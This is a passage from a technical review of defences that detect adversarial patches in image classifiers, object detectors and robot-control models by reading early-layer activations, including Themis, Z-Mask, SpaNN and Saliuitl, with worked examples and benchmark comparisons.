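### Moving the saliency threshold

Marking the top 200 activations shows where they are but not how strong they are, because it always marks 200 positions. Byrd Victorica and colleagues instead used a saliency threshold β, set as a fraction of the map's maximum, and varied it from 0 to 1. They used ResNet-50 again, with 3,334 ImageNet images, each in a clean version and in versions with one, two and four patches.

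At each threshold, they counted the important neurons and grouped them with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that joins points in dense areas and discards isolated ones. They recorded the number of clusters, the average distance between positions within a cluster, and how much that distance varied between clusters. The curves for all of these quantities differed clearly between clean and patched images, whatever the number of patches.

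The number of important neurons drops at lower thresholds in patched images than in clean ones, and the number of clusters also peaks at a lower threshold.

A small example shows why this could happen. Suppose the largest value in a clean map is 10 and much of the background lies between 4 and 6. At β = 0.4 the cut-off is 4, so all of that background counts as important. If a patch raises the largest value to 20, the cut-off at β = 0.4 becomes 8 and the same background drops out, although its values have not changed. All of it counts again only when β falls to 0.2. The patch shifts the background's part of the curve to the left, dividing its β values by the ratio of the two maxima, which is 2 here.

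A higher maximum would also move the peak in the number of clusters to a lower β, for the same reason. At a very low threshold, nearly all positions are important and merge into one cluster, and at a very high threshold, few positions remain. The number of clusters peaks in between, where the background breaks into many separate pieces.

This may also be why the number of patches matters so little, since one patch is enough to raise the maximum. Four 16×16 squares have the same total area as one 32×32 square but affect up to 484 positions instead of 361. Only 100 of these positions depend on patch pixels alone, compared with 169 for the single square. The important neurons then form up to four groups, so a rule based on finding one cluster would be a poor fit.

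On this explanation, a good part of the signal comes from a raised maximum rather than from concentrated activation, so a single bright glint in an ordinary photograph would also lower the count curve. *Saliuitl*, a later method by the same researchers, provides some indirect evidence. In a test reported in its supplement, the detection stage used only the counts, without cluster information. The method still recovered the correct label for 88.1% of effective single-patch attacks on ImageNet, compared with 88.7% for the full version, but it spoiled 1.3% of clean predictions instead of 0.7%. The arrangement of the important neurons therefore seems to help mostly with clean images, where it can separate a glint from a patch.

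Byrd Victorica and colleagues repeated the measurement on 250 images from CIFAR-10 and on two object-detection datasets, using 100 images from INRIA Person and 250 from Pascal VOC. The differences went in the same direction on every dataset, but the curves varied. The count curve for clean INRIA images lies closer to the curves for attacked images from both INRIA and CIFAR-10 than to the curve for clean CIFAR-10 images. The two object-detection datasets, which share a victim model, gave similar curves. A curve that is normal for one model can therefore look like an attack on another. The researchers say their detector's main limitation is that it must be retrained for each setting.

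The published curves show medians, with bands from the first to the third quartile. A quarter of the images lie above each band and a quarter below it, so even when two bands are well separated, several per cent of clean images can still look patched. Those images matter most for a detector that needs a very low false alarm rate.

### Does a small patch have to start strong?

Han and colleagues propose a reason for the concentration. On a clean image, the network's prediction depends on deep features of the whole picture. A patch covers only a small area, so they argue that it must produce strong activations from the first layer on, or its effect will fade before it reaches the output. Their measurements support this intuition, but they do not derive it.

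A rough calculation shows what a derivation would need. Let n be the number of first-layer positions that the patch affects, d the typical change at each, and g the factor by which the later layers turn such a change into evidence for the wrong class. If the effects simply add up, the attack succeeds when

n · g · d > Δ,

where Δ is the lead of the true class on the clean image. A small patch has a small n, so the product g · d must be large. It follows that d must be large only if something limits g. But g depends on the pattern, and the attacker chooses the pattern. Ordinary adversarial examples change each pixel by very little and still succeed, which means that g can be high for the right pattern. They also spread over the whole image, however, so n is at its maximum.

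Some evidence fits the proposed reason. Dutta and Zhang's hard-to-see patches worked less well as they shrank, as one would expect if a smaller area needs a stronger signal, although they saw that drop on a network built on attention. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, varied the strength directly. They optimised patches with the loss

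(1 − ω) · (over-activation) + ω · (attack loss),

where over-activation measures how far the values in a set of internal layers rise above normal. At ω = 1 the attacker ignores it. As ω fell, both the over-activation and the harm to the model's output decreased, and the researchers left patches with ω below 0.5 out of their training data because they did too little damage. The penalty covered internal layers in general, so the experiment ties a patch's effect to strong activations somewhere in the network and does not single out the first layer.

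A patch does not always need strong first-layer activations to fool a classifier. Dutta and Zhang's comparison attack fooled ResNet-50 almost every time, even though its limit on pixel changes allowed only small changes in the first layer. Those patches covered 14% of the image and each was made for one picture, so it is unclear whether a patch covering 1% to 5% could succeed with equally weak activations.

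Early layers can also make a network vulnerable without activating strongly. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that retraining only the early layers on adversarial images greatly reduced a network's susceptibility, while retraining only the late layers failed to make it robust. The experiment used ordinary adversarial examples, not patches. Its results support the idea that the attack starts to affect the network in the early layers, but they give no reason to expect large activations there.

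The strong first-layer activations may instead be a by-product of how patches are optimised. The standard patch objective does not penalise extreme pixel values, so optimisation can produce sharp contrasts between neighbouring pixels, which excite many first-layer filters. Measurements on standard patches cannot show whether strong activations are a by-product or necessary for the attack, since both explanations predict a concentrated map. An attack designed to keep first-layer activations low could distinguish them, because it should be much less effective only if strong activations are necessary. Han and colleagues ran an attack of this kind, which is discussed with the other adaptive tests.

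### Shallow layers against deep ones

Patches stand out more in the deep layers, but Han and colleagues argue for reading the first layer instead. They argue that deep maps are concentrated for clean images too, because a classifier responds most strongly to the parts of the picture that identify the object, so a small active region in the last layer is normal. They add that deep features mix the patch with its surroundings, which makes its effect hard to remove, and that measuring the importance of deep features takes an extra backward pass through the network to obtain gradients.

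The point about computation applies only to some measures, since calculating the size of a deep feature vector requires no gradient. The point about clean images is stronger, and work on Grad-CAM heat maps illustrates it. Subramanya, Pillai and Pirsiavash (2018) observe in *Fooling Network Interpretation in Image Classification* that such tools highlight ordinary adversarial patches. But Grad-CAM highlights something in every image, so a highlighted area alone does not indicate a patch. Subramanya and colleagues also built patches that changed both the prediction and the area that Grad-CAM highlighted as its cause.

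Han and colleagues ran their whole defence on each of the first three layers in turn. Accuracy on clean images was 58.7% with the first layer, 47.0% with the second and 54.0% with the third. They attribute the dip at the second layer to the max pooling between the first two layers, which discards information. Their defence keeps only the strongest positions of the chosen layer and deletes the rest, so these figures mainly reflect how well ResNet-50 tolerates that deletion and are poor evidence of which layer best separates patched images from clean ones.

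Rossolini and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view of the shallow layers. They worked with networks for object detection and for semantic segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. For each channel of a layer they computed the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values over 500 clean images. They then expressed each new value h as a Z-score,

z = (h − μ) / σ,

which is its distance from the normal level in standard deviations. Averaging the scores over neighbouring positions removed isolated peaks and left connected areas of over-activation.

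In shallow layers, the area under a patch showed medium to high over-activation with a sharp outline. In deeper layers, the over-activation grew but the maps became coarser. The shallow maps located active areas precisely but separated adversarial areas from harmless ones poorly, because harmless areas also over-activated the shallow layers. The effect of harmless areas did not carry through to the deep layers. Z-Mask, the defence Rossolini and colleagues built, therefore uses the deep maps to decide which areas are suspicious and the shallow maps to trace their outlines.

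The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they measured different things. Han and colleagues checked whether an image's strongest values lie close together, which is unusual in the first layer and common in the last. The Z-score compares an image's values with those of other images, and by this measure patches stand out more in deeper layers. Yu and colleagues also found that the patch's relative effect in a classifier grew with depth.

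Growth with depth is compatible with the claim that weak effects fade, since the signals that grow may be the ones that start strong. But it does mean that a patch is most abnormal somewhere after the first layer. The first layer's advantage is that it shows exactly where the patch is, before the network has mixed the patch with the rest of the picture. Rossolini and colleagues say they cannot explain why some layers react more than others and that a theoretical account would need further work, so for now the choice of layer rests on observation.

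### Other causes of a concentrated map

The main weakness of the first-layer signal is that over-activation in shallow layers can be harmless, as Rossolini and colleagues saw. First-layer filters respond to edges and fine texture, which are common in photographs. In a picture of a striped flag against a clear sky or a printed page on a bare table, most of the strongest positions could be in one place. Up to a quarter of the clean images in the ImageNet measurement had three clusters or fewer, and some of them may be pictures like these.

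Both ImageNet measurements compared images with an adversarial patch to images with no patch, so any busy square pasted into a picture might have produced some of the difference. The toaster photograph that Brown and colleagues used as a control in their attack experiments would also work here as a harmless patch for comparison. If it concentrated the map as much as the optimised patch, the signal would indicate pasted or high-contrast objects in general, and a detector would raise false alarms on stickers, posters and logos.

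Adding up the channels also discards most of what the first layer computes. Convolution is linear, so if a detector sums the raw outputs of the 64 filters w_c, the result is

M = Σ_c (w_c ∗ x) = (Σ_c w_c) ∗ x,

where ∗ stands for convolution. The map is then the response of one 7×7 filter, the sum of all 64. Reading the map after the rectifier avoids this, because the rectifier sets negative responses to zero before the sum. *Saliuitl* does so, and takes its map from the max-pooling step that follows. Even then, an adversarial pattern and a natural texture with the same total look identical.

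Much of the signal may already be present in the pixels. Byrd Victorica and colleagues made the same threshold measurement on the entropy of small windows of the image, which is high where pixel values are varied and hard to predict. The number of high-entropy windows also gave differently shaped curves for clean and patched images, without using the victim model. This fits the idea that the first-layer map mainly reflects how busy a patch looks, although the two measurements could detect partly different sets of images.

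The two groups tested a universal toaster patch, patches made for single images, and patches that hide objects from a detector, so the pattern is not limited to one kind of attack. But neither group measured patches with a strict limit on contrast, such as those of Dutta and Zhang, which should change the first-layer map much less.

Patch shape may matter as well. *Saliuitl* reports that clustering took longer on clean images and on images with triangular patches than on images with any number of rectangular patches. The paper conjectures that square filters respond to a triangle with a sparser pattern of important neurons. If so, the activations from a triangular patch would look more like those from a clean image. However, the triangles in that test were reshaped squares that rarely fooled ResNet-50.

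The measurements come from older networks, ResNet-50 from 2015 and the object detector YOLOv2 from 2016, and counting the 200 strongest positions suits ResNet-50 in particular. ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, opens with 4×4 filters and a stride of 4. For a 224×224-pixel image, its first map has 56 × 56 = 3,136 positions, and a 32×32 patch affects at most 9 × 9 = 81 of them. At least 119 of the 200 strongest positions would therefore lie outside the patch, even if the patch produced the strongest activations in the image, and the test that found one cluster in ResNet-50 would find scattered ones here. A threshold relative to the maximum avoids this problem, but using one would require measuring its curves again for each new first layer.

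## How detectors turn activation concentration into an alarm

A detector has to reduce an activation map with thousands of values to one decision. Themis and Z-Mask (both 2022) search for suspicious regions. SpaNN and Saliuitl (both 2025) summarise how the whole map changes as the saliency threshold rises, then classify that summary with a small neural network.

### Themis: cover the dense windows

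Themis is a defence for video object detection that also works on single images. Han, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Real-Time Robust Video Object Detection System Against Physical-World Adversarial Attacks*, developed it from *ScaleCert*. Finding the k strongest positions, as *ScaleCert* does, is slow in hardware, so Themis compares each position with a fraction β of the map's maximum:

B(i, j) = 1 if M(i, j) ≥ β · max(M), and 0 otherwise.

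The ones in this binary map B are the important neurons. A square window of n × n positions slides over B one position at a time, and it becomes a patch candidate if important neurons fill at least a share θ of it:

Σ B(i, j) over the window ≥ θ · n².

Han and colleagues set β to 0.75 and θ to 0.85, and make the window as large as the largest patch they expect. When candidate windows overlap by more than 30%, Themis treats them as one.

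A dense window may be only a harmless texture, so Themis covers each candidate window in turn and runs the victim model again. If a single patch controls the output, covering a harmless area leaves the attacker's label in place, while covering the patch should restore the true one. Themis therefore compares the new labels with each other and with the original image's label. If exactly one label differs and the others all agree, it raises the alarm and returns the odd label as the corrected answer. If there is only one candidate, it raises the alarm when covering it changes the label. Otherwise it treats the image as clean and returns the majority label.

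Byrd Victorica and colleagues used a simpler rule when they compared Themis with their own detector, one that raises the alarm if covering any candidate changes the output. The two rules can disagree when there are several candidates. Suppose a clean picture of a dog has three candidates, and covering them gives "dog", "cat" and "fox". The simpler rule raises a false alarm, but the original rule does not, because the remaining labels never all agree.

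Under both rules, the alarm depends on the victim model's output. A patch that fails to fool the model usually raises no alarm, because covering it doesn't change the predicted label. Covering the main object in a clean image can change the label and cause a false alarm.

The density rule also makes Themis depend on the attacker using one patch of roughly the expected size. Even if every position under a square patch is important, the patch must be at least √0.85 = 92% as wide as the window to fill 85% of it. If an attacker splits the expected area into two equal squares, each fills at most half of the window, and each of four fills at most a quarter. A right triangle with the same area and two equal sides fills at most 83%, just under the limit. These figures exclude nearby texture and positions just outside a patch's edge, which can add to the count. Lowering θ would let such patches reach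 the covering test, but it would also produce more candidates in clean images. Covering one of several patches may still not change the output if the others are enough to determine it.

Each candidate requires an extra run of the victim model, which is a problem for live video. Han and colleagues therefore apply the full procedure to only one frame in ten. For the frames in between, Themis uses optical flow, an estimate of how pixels move between frames. It either moves the cover along with the patch or carries forward the cleaned features of the last fully checked frame. Themis also reuses calculations within a frame. If it covers 50×50 pixels of a 224×224-pixel image, it recalculates only a 53×53 region in the first layer.

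### Z-Mask: combine shallow and deep layers

Z-Mask, by Rossolini and colleagues, does not need to cover candidates one by one. For each chosen layer, it averages the Z-scores z (each activation's distance from its normal level) over a series of shrinking windows and multiplies the results:

a_0 = 1,  a_i = A_i(z) ⊙ a_{i−1} / max|a_{i−1}|,  for i = 1, …, m.

A_i replaces each value with the average over the window around it. Large windows detect broad over-active areas, and small ones sharpen their outlines. A 10×10 window containing a single score of 50 among zeros averages only 0.5, while one filled with scores of 5 averages 5. The layer's heat map is the average of |a_m| over the layer's channels.

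Z-Mask merges the heat maps from several shallow layers into one map, H_S, by taking the largest value at each position. It does the same for a set that includes deeper layers, which gives H_D. Two small blocks then combine the maps. Each block applies the function

S(h) = sigmoid(w_2 · tanh(w_1 · h + b_1) + b_2),

where tanh and sigmoid are S-shaped functions. The result is a smooth version of a threshold, with four adjustable numbers per block. One block turns H_D into a region of interest. Z-Mask multiplies this region by H_S and passes the product through the other block, which produces a soft mask M̃ with values between 0 and 1. The detection score is

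d = Σ (H_S ⊙ H_D ⊙ M̃) / Σ M̃,

the average product of the two heat maps, weighted by the mask. If d exceeds a threshold λ_0, Z-Mask raises the alarm and covers the pixels where M̃ is above 0.5.

Rossolini and colleagues fitted the eight numbers on 500 images with pasted patches, using the patches' known outlines as the correct answer. They chose λ_0 from the ROC curve. With so few parameters, the decision is easy to follow. To lower d, an attacker has to reduce the over-activation or spoil the mask.

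The design does not limit the number or shape of patches, and it can flag a patch that leaves the output unchanged. However, averaging would dilute the signal from a patch much smaller than the averaging windows. For object detection, the windows on the shallow maps range from 40×40 down to 10×10 positions on a 400×500 grid. Rossolini and colleagues also had to select the layers for each model, and they leave automatic selection to future work.

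### SpaNN: read the map at twenty thresholds

Byrd Victorica and colleagues argue against relying on a single saliency threshold. The best value depends on the dataset, the victim model and the attack, so someone has to tune it for each setting, and an attacker who knows the value can design a patch whose activations look normal at that value. SpaNN instead computes the same kind of binary map as Themis at each of 20 thresholds, β = 0, 0.05, …, 0.95.

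It then groups the important neurons in each map with DBSCAN. This algorithm has two settings, a distance ε and a minimum number of points, which SpaNN sets to 1 and 4. A point is a core point if at least four points lie within ε of it. In scikit-learn, the Python library whose DBSCAN *Saliuitl* uses, this count includes the point itself. Core points within ε of each other belong to the same cluster. Any other point joins a cluster if it lies within ε of one of the cluster's core points, and DBSCAN discards the rest as outliers.

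With ε = 1, a position's only neighbours are those directly above, below, left and right, since a diagonal neighbour is √2 away. A core point needs at least three of these neighbours to be important. No point in a 2×2 block has that many, so the block does not form a cluster. In a 3×3 block, the centre and the middle of each side are core points, and the corners join their cluster. A straight line one position wide has no core points, so thin edges add to the number of important neurons without adding to the clusters.

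SpaNN computes four features at each threshold:

- the number of important neurons;
- the number of clusters;
- the average distance between two points in the same cluster, averaged over all clusters;
- the standard deviation of that average distance from cluster to cluster.

With 20 thresholds, this gives four curves of 20 values each. SpaNN rescales each curve to lie between −1 and 1, which keeps its shape but removes its absolute height. A small one-dimensional convolutional network then turns the curves into a score between 0 and 1. Its filters slide along the thresholds and combine two neighbouring values at a time. The network has two convolutional layers of 12 channels each, followed by two fully connected layers of 576 units each and the output. These sizes give about 417,000 parameters, nearly all in the fully connected layers.

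The network learns from clean images and copies with a single patch. It needs only 250 images and their patched copies for CIFAR-10, and 123 for the INRIA pedestrian photographs. Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained a version without adversarial patches, teaching it to separate the curves of clean images from random numbers that stood in for attacks.

### A worked example

An example 12×12 activation map has the value 1 everywhere except in four separate blocks of texture. One is a 4×4 block with the value 7, and the others are 3×3 blocks with the values 10, 5 and 3. The patched version differs only by the patch, a 3×3 block with the value 20 that lies on the background and does not touch the other blocks.

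The distance features require the average distance between two points in a block. A 3×3 block has 36 pairs of points: 12 at distance 1, eight at √2, six at 2, eight at √5 and two at √8. The distances add up to 58.86, so the average is 1.63. The same calculation for the 120 pairs in a 4×4 block gives 2.14.

At β = 0.4, the cut-off in the clean map is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The blocks with values 10, 7 and 5 remain, giving 9 + 16 + 9 = 34 important neurons in three clusters. Their average distances are 1.63, 2.14 and 1.63, with a mean of 1.80 and a standard deviation of 0.24. In the patched map, the maximum is 20, so the cut-off is 8. Only the patch and the block with value 10 remain, giving 18 important neurons in two clusters. Both clusters have an average distance of 1.63, so the standard deviation is zero.

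| β | Map | Cut-off | Important neurons | Clusters | Mean distance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Clean | 2 | 43 | 4 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | Patched | 4 | 43 | 4 | 1.76 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | Clean | 4 | 34 | 3 | 1.80 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 | Patched | 8 | 18 | 2 | 1.63 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Clean | 6 | 25 | 2 | 1.89 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | Patched | 12 | 9 | 1 | 1.63 | 0 |

At β = 0.2, all four features are the same in both maps. The patch adds a 3×3 block but also raises the cut-off enough to remove the faintest one. A detector that used only this threshold would miss the patch. At 0.4 and 0.6, the maps differ clearly because the number of important neurons falls much faster in the patched map.

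With β = 0.75 and a 3×3 window, Themis would find one candidate in each map. The cut-off is 7.5 in the clean map, which leaves only the block with the value 10, and 15 in the patched map, which leaves only the patch. Both blocks fill the window, so Themis can distinguish the two images only by covering the candidates and checking whether the label changes.

The example also shows a limit of using many thresholds. Suppose the attacker weakens the patch to the value 10, which leaves the maximum unchanged. The patch then adds one cluster and nine important neurons at every threshold shown, as an extra textured object would, so the neuron counts rise from 43, 34 and 25 to 52, 43 and 34. If SpaNN used only these three thresholds, rescaling would turn both series into 1, 0 and −1, and the same would happen to the numbers of clusters. The two distance curves would still differ slightly. All 20 binary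 maps come from the same activation map and use the same maximum, so a patch that stays below that maximum can weaken the signal at many thresholds at once. Such a patch helps the attacker only if it still fools the victim model.

### How much do the extra thresholds add?

Byrd Victorica and colleagues tested SpaNN with 4, 10, 20 and 50 thresholds. On ImageNet images with one patch, accuracy rose from 93.4% with 4 thresholds to 96.6% with 20, and 50 thresholds added almost nothing. On Pascal VOC, accuracy was lower with 50 thresholds than with 20, and the researchers suspect this was because the detector overfitted its small training set.

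Four thresholds therefore give most of the performance. The smallest set tested had four, so the experiment does not show whether several thresholds work better than one. Comparing the results with Themis does not show this either, because Themis also has a different density rule, a covering test and no trained network. Byrd Victorica and colleagues' case against a single threshold is plausible, but testing it directly would require training the same network on the features from one threshold.

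The number of features has a similarly modest effect. When Byrd Victorica and colleagues removed each feature in turn and retrained the detector, the full set of four gave the best accuracy on three of the four datasets. On the fourth, INRIA, dropping the standard deviation improved accuracy slightly.

*Saliuitl* reports a test with four other features, the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of each binary map. Because a binary map contains only zeros and ones, the share of ones, p, determines all four. The mean is p, the variance is p(1 − p), and the skewness and kurtosis also depend only on p. The four features therefore contain the same information as the number of important neurons. This version still recovered 87.6% of effective single-patch attacks on ImageNet, about one percentage point less than the default. Like the earlier test with counts alone, this suggests that the detector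 gets most of its useful information from the count curve.

The type of classifier also seems to matter little. A support vector machine, an older method that draws a boundary between two classes, gave results similar to the small network's in most tests.

### Saliuitl: detect first, then repair

*Saliuitl* extends SpaNN from detection to recovery. It uses the same four features and network design, with 20 thresholds, but takes its map from the first max-pooling layer (56×56 positions in ResNet-50), where no value is negative. At β = 0, every position therefore counts as important in every image, so only the other 19 thresholds provide information.

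If the detection score is below a chosen cut-off, Saliuitl returns the victim model's original answer. If it reaches the cut-off, Saliuitl starts to repair the image, working from the highest threshold down:

1. It takes the important neurons at the current threshold and keeps those that belong to a DBSCAN cluster.
2. It marks all the pixels in their receptive fields, which are 11×11-pixel squares in ResNet-50.
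3. It fills the marked pixels by biharmonic inpainting, which continues the surrounding colours smoothly into the gap.
4. It runs the victim model on the repaired image. If the label has changed, it returns the new label and stops.
5. Otherwise it moves to the next lower threshold, which marks a larger area. It gives up when the marked area reaches half of the image or no thresholds remain.

In the patched toy map, the cut-off at β = 0.95 is 19. Only the patch is above it, so Saliuitl would cover the patch in the first step. Saliuitl uses the important neurons to choose what to cover, so it can repair several patches at once and does not need a window of a particular shape.

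For object detection, Saliuitl continues after the output changes, until it reaches the area limit or runs out of thresholds. It adds newly found objects to the original results and merges overlapping boxes of the same class.

For classification, Saliuitl stops at the first changed label, which might also be wrong if covering only part of a patch weakens the attacker's label enough for another wrong label to win. A false alarm can also do harm, since Saliuitl keeps covering more of a clean image until the label changes or it reaches a limit on the covered area. In the clean toy map, it would cover the blocks in order of strength, starting with the one whose value is 10. The area limit offers some protection. On ImageNet and CIFAR-10, clean images tend to reach it at a higher threshold than patched ones, so their repair usually ends sooner. The detection stage still has to keep most clean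 images out of repair.

### Cost and assumptions

SpaNN and Saliuitl run DBSCAN once per threshold, so detection time grows roughly in proportion to the number of thresholds. It does not grow with the number of patches, because the algorithm processes the whole map whether it contains one patch or four. Clean images take longer because their activations are more even, which leaves more important neurons to cluster.

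Clustering takes far longer than the small network, which needs only one or two milliseconds. Calculating the distances within a large cluster can be slow because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of points. A cluster that fills the 56×56 map has 3,136 points and about 4.9 million pairs. Saliuitl therefore draws a random sample of 1,000 points from any cluster with more than 1,000, which reduces the number of pairs to 499,500.

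Byrd Victorica and colleagues recommend ten thresholds as a good compromise between accuracy and speed. With ten or fewer, SpaNN needs almost as little computation as Themis. With larger sets, Saliuitl can take longer than some defences with mathematical guarantees. Saliuitl's repair stage takes more computation than detection, so running it only after an alarm avoids much of that computation when attacks are rare.

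The designs also differ in what they assume about the patch:

| Detector | Size | Number | Shape | Can flag a patch that does not change the output? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Themis | Close to a known upper limit | One | Must fill most of a square window | Rarely |
| Z-Mask | Large enough to survive averaging | Any | Any | Yes |
| SpaNN | No stated limit | Any | Any | Yes |
| Saliuitl | No stated limit for detection; repair stops at half the image | Any | Any | Yes |

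Some of SpaNN's and Saliuitl's assumptions are in their training data rather than their formulas. Their classification detectors were trained on single square patches of 32×32 pixels. The design doesn't guarantee that they will work on much smaller patches or unfamiliar shapes, and *Saliuitl* acknowledges that triangular patches are especially difficult.

### Detection inside robot-control models

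More recent work applies activation-based detection to robots. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction and produces movements for a robot. Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *Detect and Suppress*, built a detector for such models that reads an internal layer. For the model π0.5, this is layer 5 of its language-model part. They average the layer's activations over all tokens, the pieces into which the model divides its input, to get one vector h̄. A linear probe then estimates the probability of an attack:

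p = sigmoid(w · h̄ + b).

The averaging removes all information about where the activations were strong, so the probe does not use activation concentration. It depends on which internal features are active.

When p exceeds a threshold, the defence suppresses one feature that tends to be active when a patch is present. Horiba and colleagues found this feature with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The defence replaces each token's activation h with h − λzd, where z is the feature's strength, d is its direction, and λ sets how strongly the defence suppresses it.

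They tested π0.5 in 500 simulated runs for each condition, with a patch that appeared either three or ten times per run. The probe detected 82% and 85% of the attacked observations, with false alarm rates of 0.4% and 0.7%. With ten appearances, the defence raised the robot's success rate from 26.0% to 32.4%. With three, the rate rose from 46.8% to 49.2%, a difference small enough to be chance.

As with Saliuitl, acting only after an alarm mattered. With no attack, suppressing the feature all the time cut π0.5's success rate from 54.4% to 35.2%, while suppressing it only after an alarm left the rate almost unchanged. On a second model, SmolVLA, the no-attack success rate fell from 41.4% to 36.6% even when the defence acted only after an alarm. Horiba and colleagues made one universal patch for each model and left unseen attacks to future work, so the probe may have learned to recognise that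 patch rather than adversarial patches in general.

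## Detection results on patches that ignore the detector

Most published tests of patch detectors use patches whose makers tried only to fool the victim model. This is a best case for the detector, because the patches are not optimised to evade it. A high score on these tests is therefore no evidence that the detector would catch a patch designed to keep first-layer activations low.

### The benchmark

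Byrd Victorica and colleagues ran the main comparison of first-layer detectors, attacking ResNet-50 on ImageNet and CIFAR-10, and YOLOv2 on INRIA Person and Pascal VOC. For classification, they kept only images that ResNet-50 labels correctly and made a separate patch for each one. *Saliuitl*, which splits the data in the same proportions, reports 37,065 test images for ImageNet and 9,423 for CIFAR-10. Every clean image has one attacked copy, so half of each test set is clean.

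The object detection experiments used one published patch that hides objects from the detector. It was made with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, and looks more like a natural picture than most patches do. The patch covers 20% of the box around an object, or 10% for each patch in the two-patch version. SpaNN was trained on images with a different patch.

The comparison includes two detectors that do not read the victim model's activations. Jedi covers the parts of an image that have unusually high entropy and flags the image if the model's output changes. NAPGuard is an object detector trained to find patches.

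On an evenly split test set,

accuracy = (detection rate + 1 − false alarm rate) / 2,

so a detector that never raises the alarm scores 50%, and so does one that guesses. The table gives accuracies in per cent.

| Dataset | Patches | Effective? | SpaNN | Themis | Jedi | NAPGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1 | Yes | 96.7 | 97.7 | 89.1 | 69.8 |
| ImageNet | 1 | No | 96.4 | 59.2 | 49.8 | 69.0 |
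| ImageNet | 2 | Yes | 96.6 | 63.9 | 83.0 | 75.8 |
| ImageNet | 4 | Yes | 97.3 | 57.8 | 80.0 | 88.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | Yes | 98.8 | 95.0 | 90.2 | 75.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | Yes | 99.8 | 69.2 | 62.0 | 93.4 |
| INRIA | 1 | Yes | 90.2 | 87.9 | 68.9 | 65.9 |
| INRIA | 2 | Yes | 95.1 | 92.6 | 62.3 | 70.5 |
| Pascal VOC | 1 | Yes | 86.1 | 80.5 | 65.2 | 56.7 |
| Pascal VOC | 2 | Yes | 91.2 | 83.5 | 62.3 | 65.1 |

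These results are for each detector's best setting. A defender has to choose the setting without knowing the attack, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

### One patch, several patches and harmless patches

Themis assumes a single square patch of known size, and it narrowly beats SpaNN on ImageNet when there is one effective patch of that kind. When the attacker splits the same area into four squares, Themis's accuracy drops to 57.8%, which means its detection rate is only about 16 points higher than its false alarm rate.

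The density rule is probably not the only reason, because Byrd Victorica and colleagues varied both of Themis's thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95, and many of those settings would accept a window that a small patch only partly fills. Covering one of four patches also leaves the other three in place, so the label may well stay wrong. NAPGuard does better when there are more patches, presumably because it has more chances to find one.

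In object detection, a second patch does not make Themis less effective. The two patches are shrunken copies of one design and were not optimised to work together, so covering either one may be enough for the object detector to find the hidden person again.

On ineffective patches, Themis's accuracy falls to 59.2% and Jedi's falls to chance, because both detectors rely on a change in the victim model's output. SpaNN does not rely on this change, so its accuracy stays almost the same.

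An ineffective patch does no harm, and only about a tenth of the single patches on ImageNet were ineffective. Weighting effective and ineffective patches by how often they occurred gives an accuracy over all single patches of about 94% for Themis and about 97% for SpaNN. An operator who wants to detect attempted attacks, even those that fail, has more reason to prefer SpaNN.

The INRIA figures come from few images. The single patch was effective on 66 of the 288 test photographs (23%), so the first INRIA row covers 132 images, counting the clean versions. SpaNN leads Themis by three images in that row. The Pascal VOC test is about 17 times larger and is stronger evidence for SpaNN's advantage in object detection, although SpaNN's accuracy is lowest there.

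### Unfamiliar patches

SpaNN had not seen the classification test patches before, but it had trained on patches of the same size made by the same procedure. The object-detection results are a stricter test because they include a patch made by a different method. SpaNN scored 97.6% on INRIA and 95.7% on Pascal VOC against patches made by the same method as its training patches. Against the unfamiliar, more natural-looking patch, its accuracy over effective and ineffective attacks together works out to about 92% on INRIA and 85% on Pascal VOC, which is roughly 6 and 11 points lower.

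Byrd Victorica and colleagues also trained SpaNN on one type of attack on classifiers and tested it on another. The training patches were 32×32-pixel copies of a patch designed for an object detector, and the test patch was a universal "electric guitar" patch of 50×50 pixels. SpaNN still performed well with one, two and four patches, and it beat NAPGuard in every test except the one with four patches on ImageNet, where the two were close.

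A broader test used GAP, a dataset of 25 kinds of patch, which its makers grouped into three levels of difficulty. NAPGuard was trained on the easiest group, so the comparison used the other two. The middle group has 828 attacked images with eight kinds of patch, and the hardest has 584 with six kinds, one of which is the patch from the main benchmark. SpaNN outperformed NAPGuard on both groups, and its results hardly changed between them, while NAPGuard did clearly worse on the hardest group.

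These results are good evidence that SpaNN can detect many kinds of patch, but they provide almost no information about its false alarm rate, because the two groups contain only 22 and 16 clean images. In the smaller group, a single false alarm adds more than six percentage points to the measured rate. A detector with no false alarms on those 16 images could still have a true rate as high as 17%, at the 95% confidence level.

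### Training without attacks

The version of SpaNN trained only on clean images and random numbers came within three percentage points of the standard version on three of the four datasets. With 20 thresholds and one patch, it scored 93.8% against the standard version's 96.6% on ImageNet, 97.2% against 98.6% on CIFAR-10, and 96.2% against 97.6% on INRIA. The gap was much wider on Pascal VOC, where it scored 84.2% against 95.7%. With the unfamiliar patch, its accuracy on Pascal VOC fell to 71.7%, below the roughly 77% that Themis reached.

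The network could learn to separate its two training classes without learning to detect patches. As the threshold rises, the number of important neurons never increases in either clean or patched images, whereas random numbers go up and down. A network that relied only on this difference would classify patched images as clean. The results suggest that the network usually learned a narrower description of clean curves, but the training does not guarantee this.

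The reported accuracies also use the best alarm cut-off for each test. Finding that cut-off requires attacked images, but someone with only clean images could set one based on the false alarm rate on those images.

### Which features carry the result

Byrd Victorica and colleagues removed SpaNN's features one at a time, and also used SHAP, a method that divides a model's output among its inputs, to estimate how much each feature contributed to individual detection scores. The ranking of the features differed between datasets, and in every dataset each feature mattered for some images.

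The SpaNN paper concludes that all four features help keep accuracy stable, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that they improve accuracy. On CIFAR-10, for example, SpaNN without the standard deviation feature got worse between 10 and 20 thresholds and recovered at 50. The paper calls this counterintuitive, and a swing like that could be due to chance in training.

### Recovering the right answer

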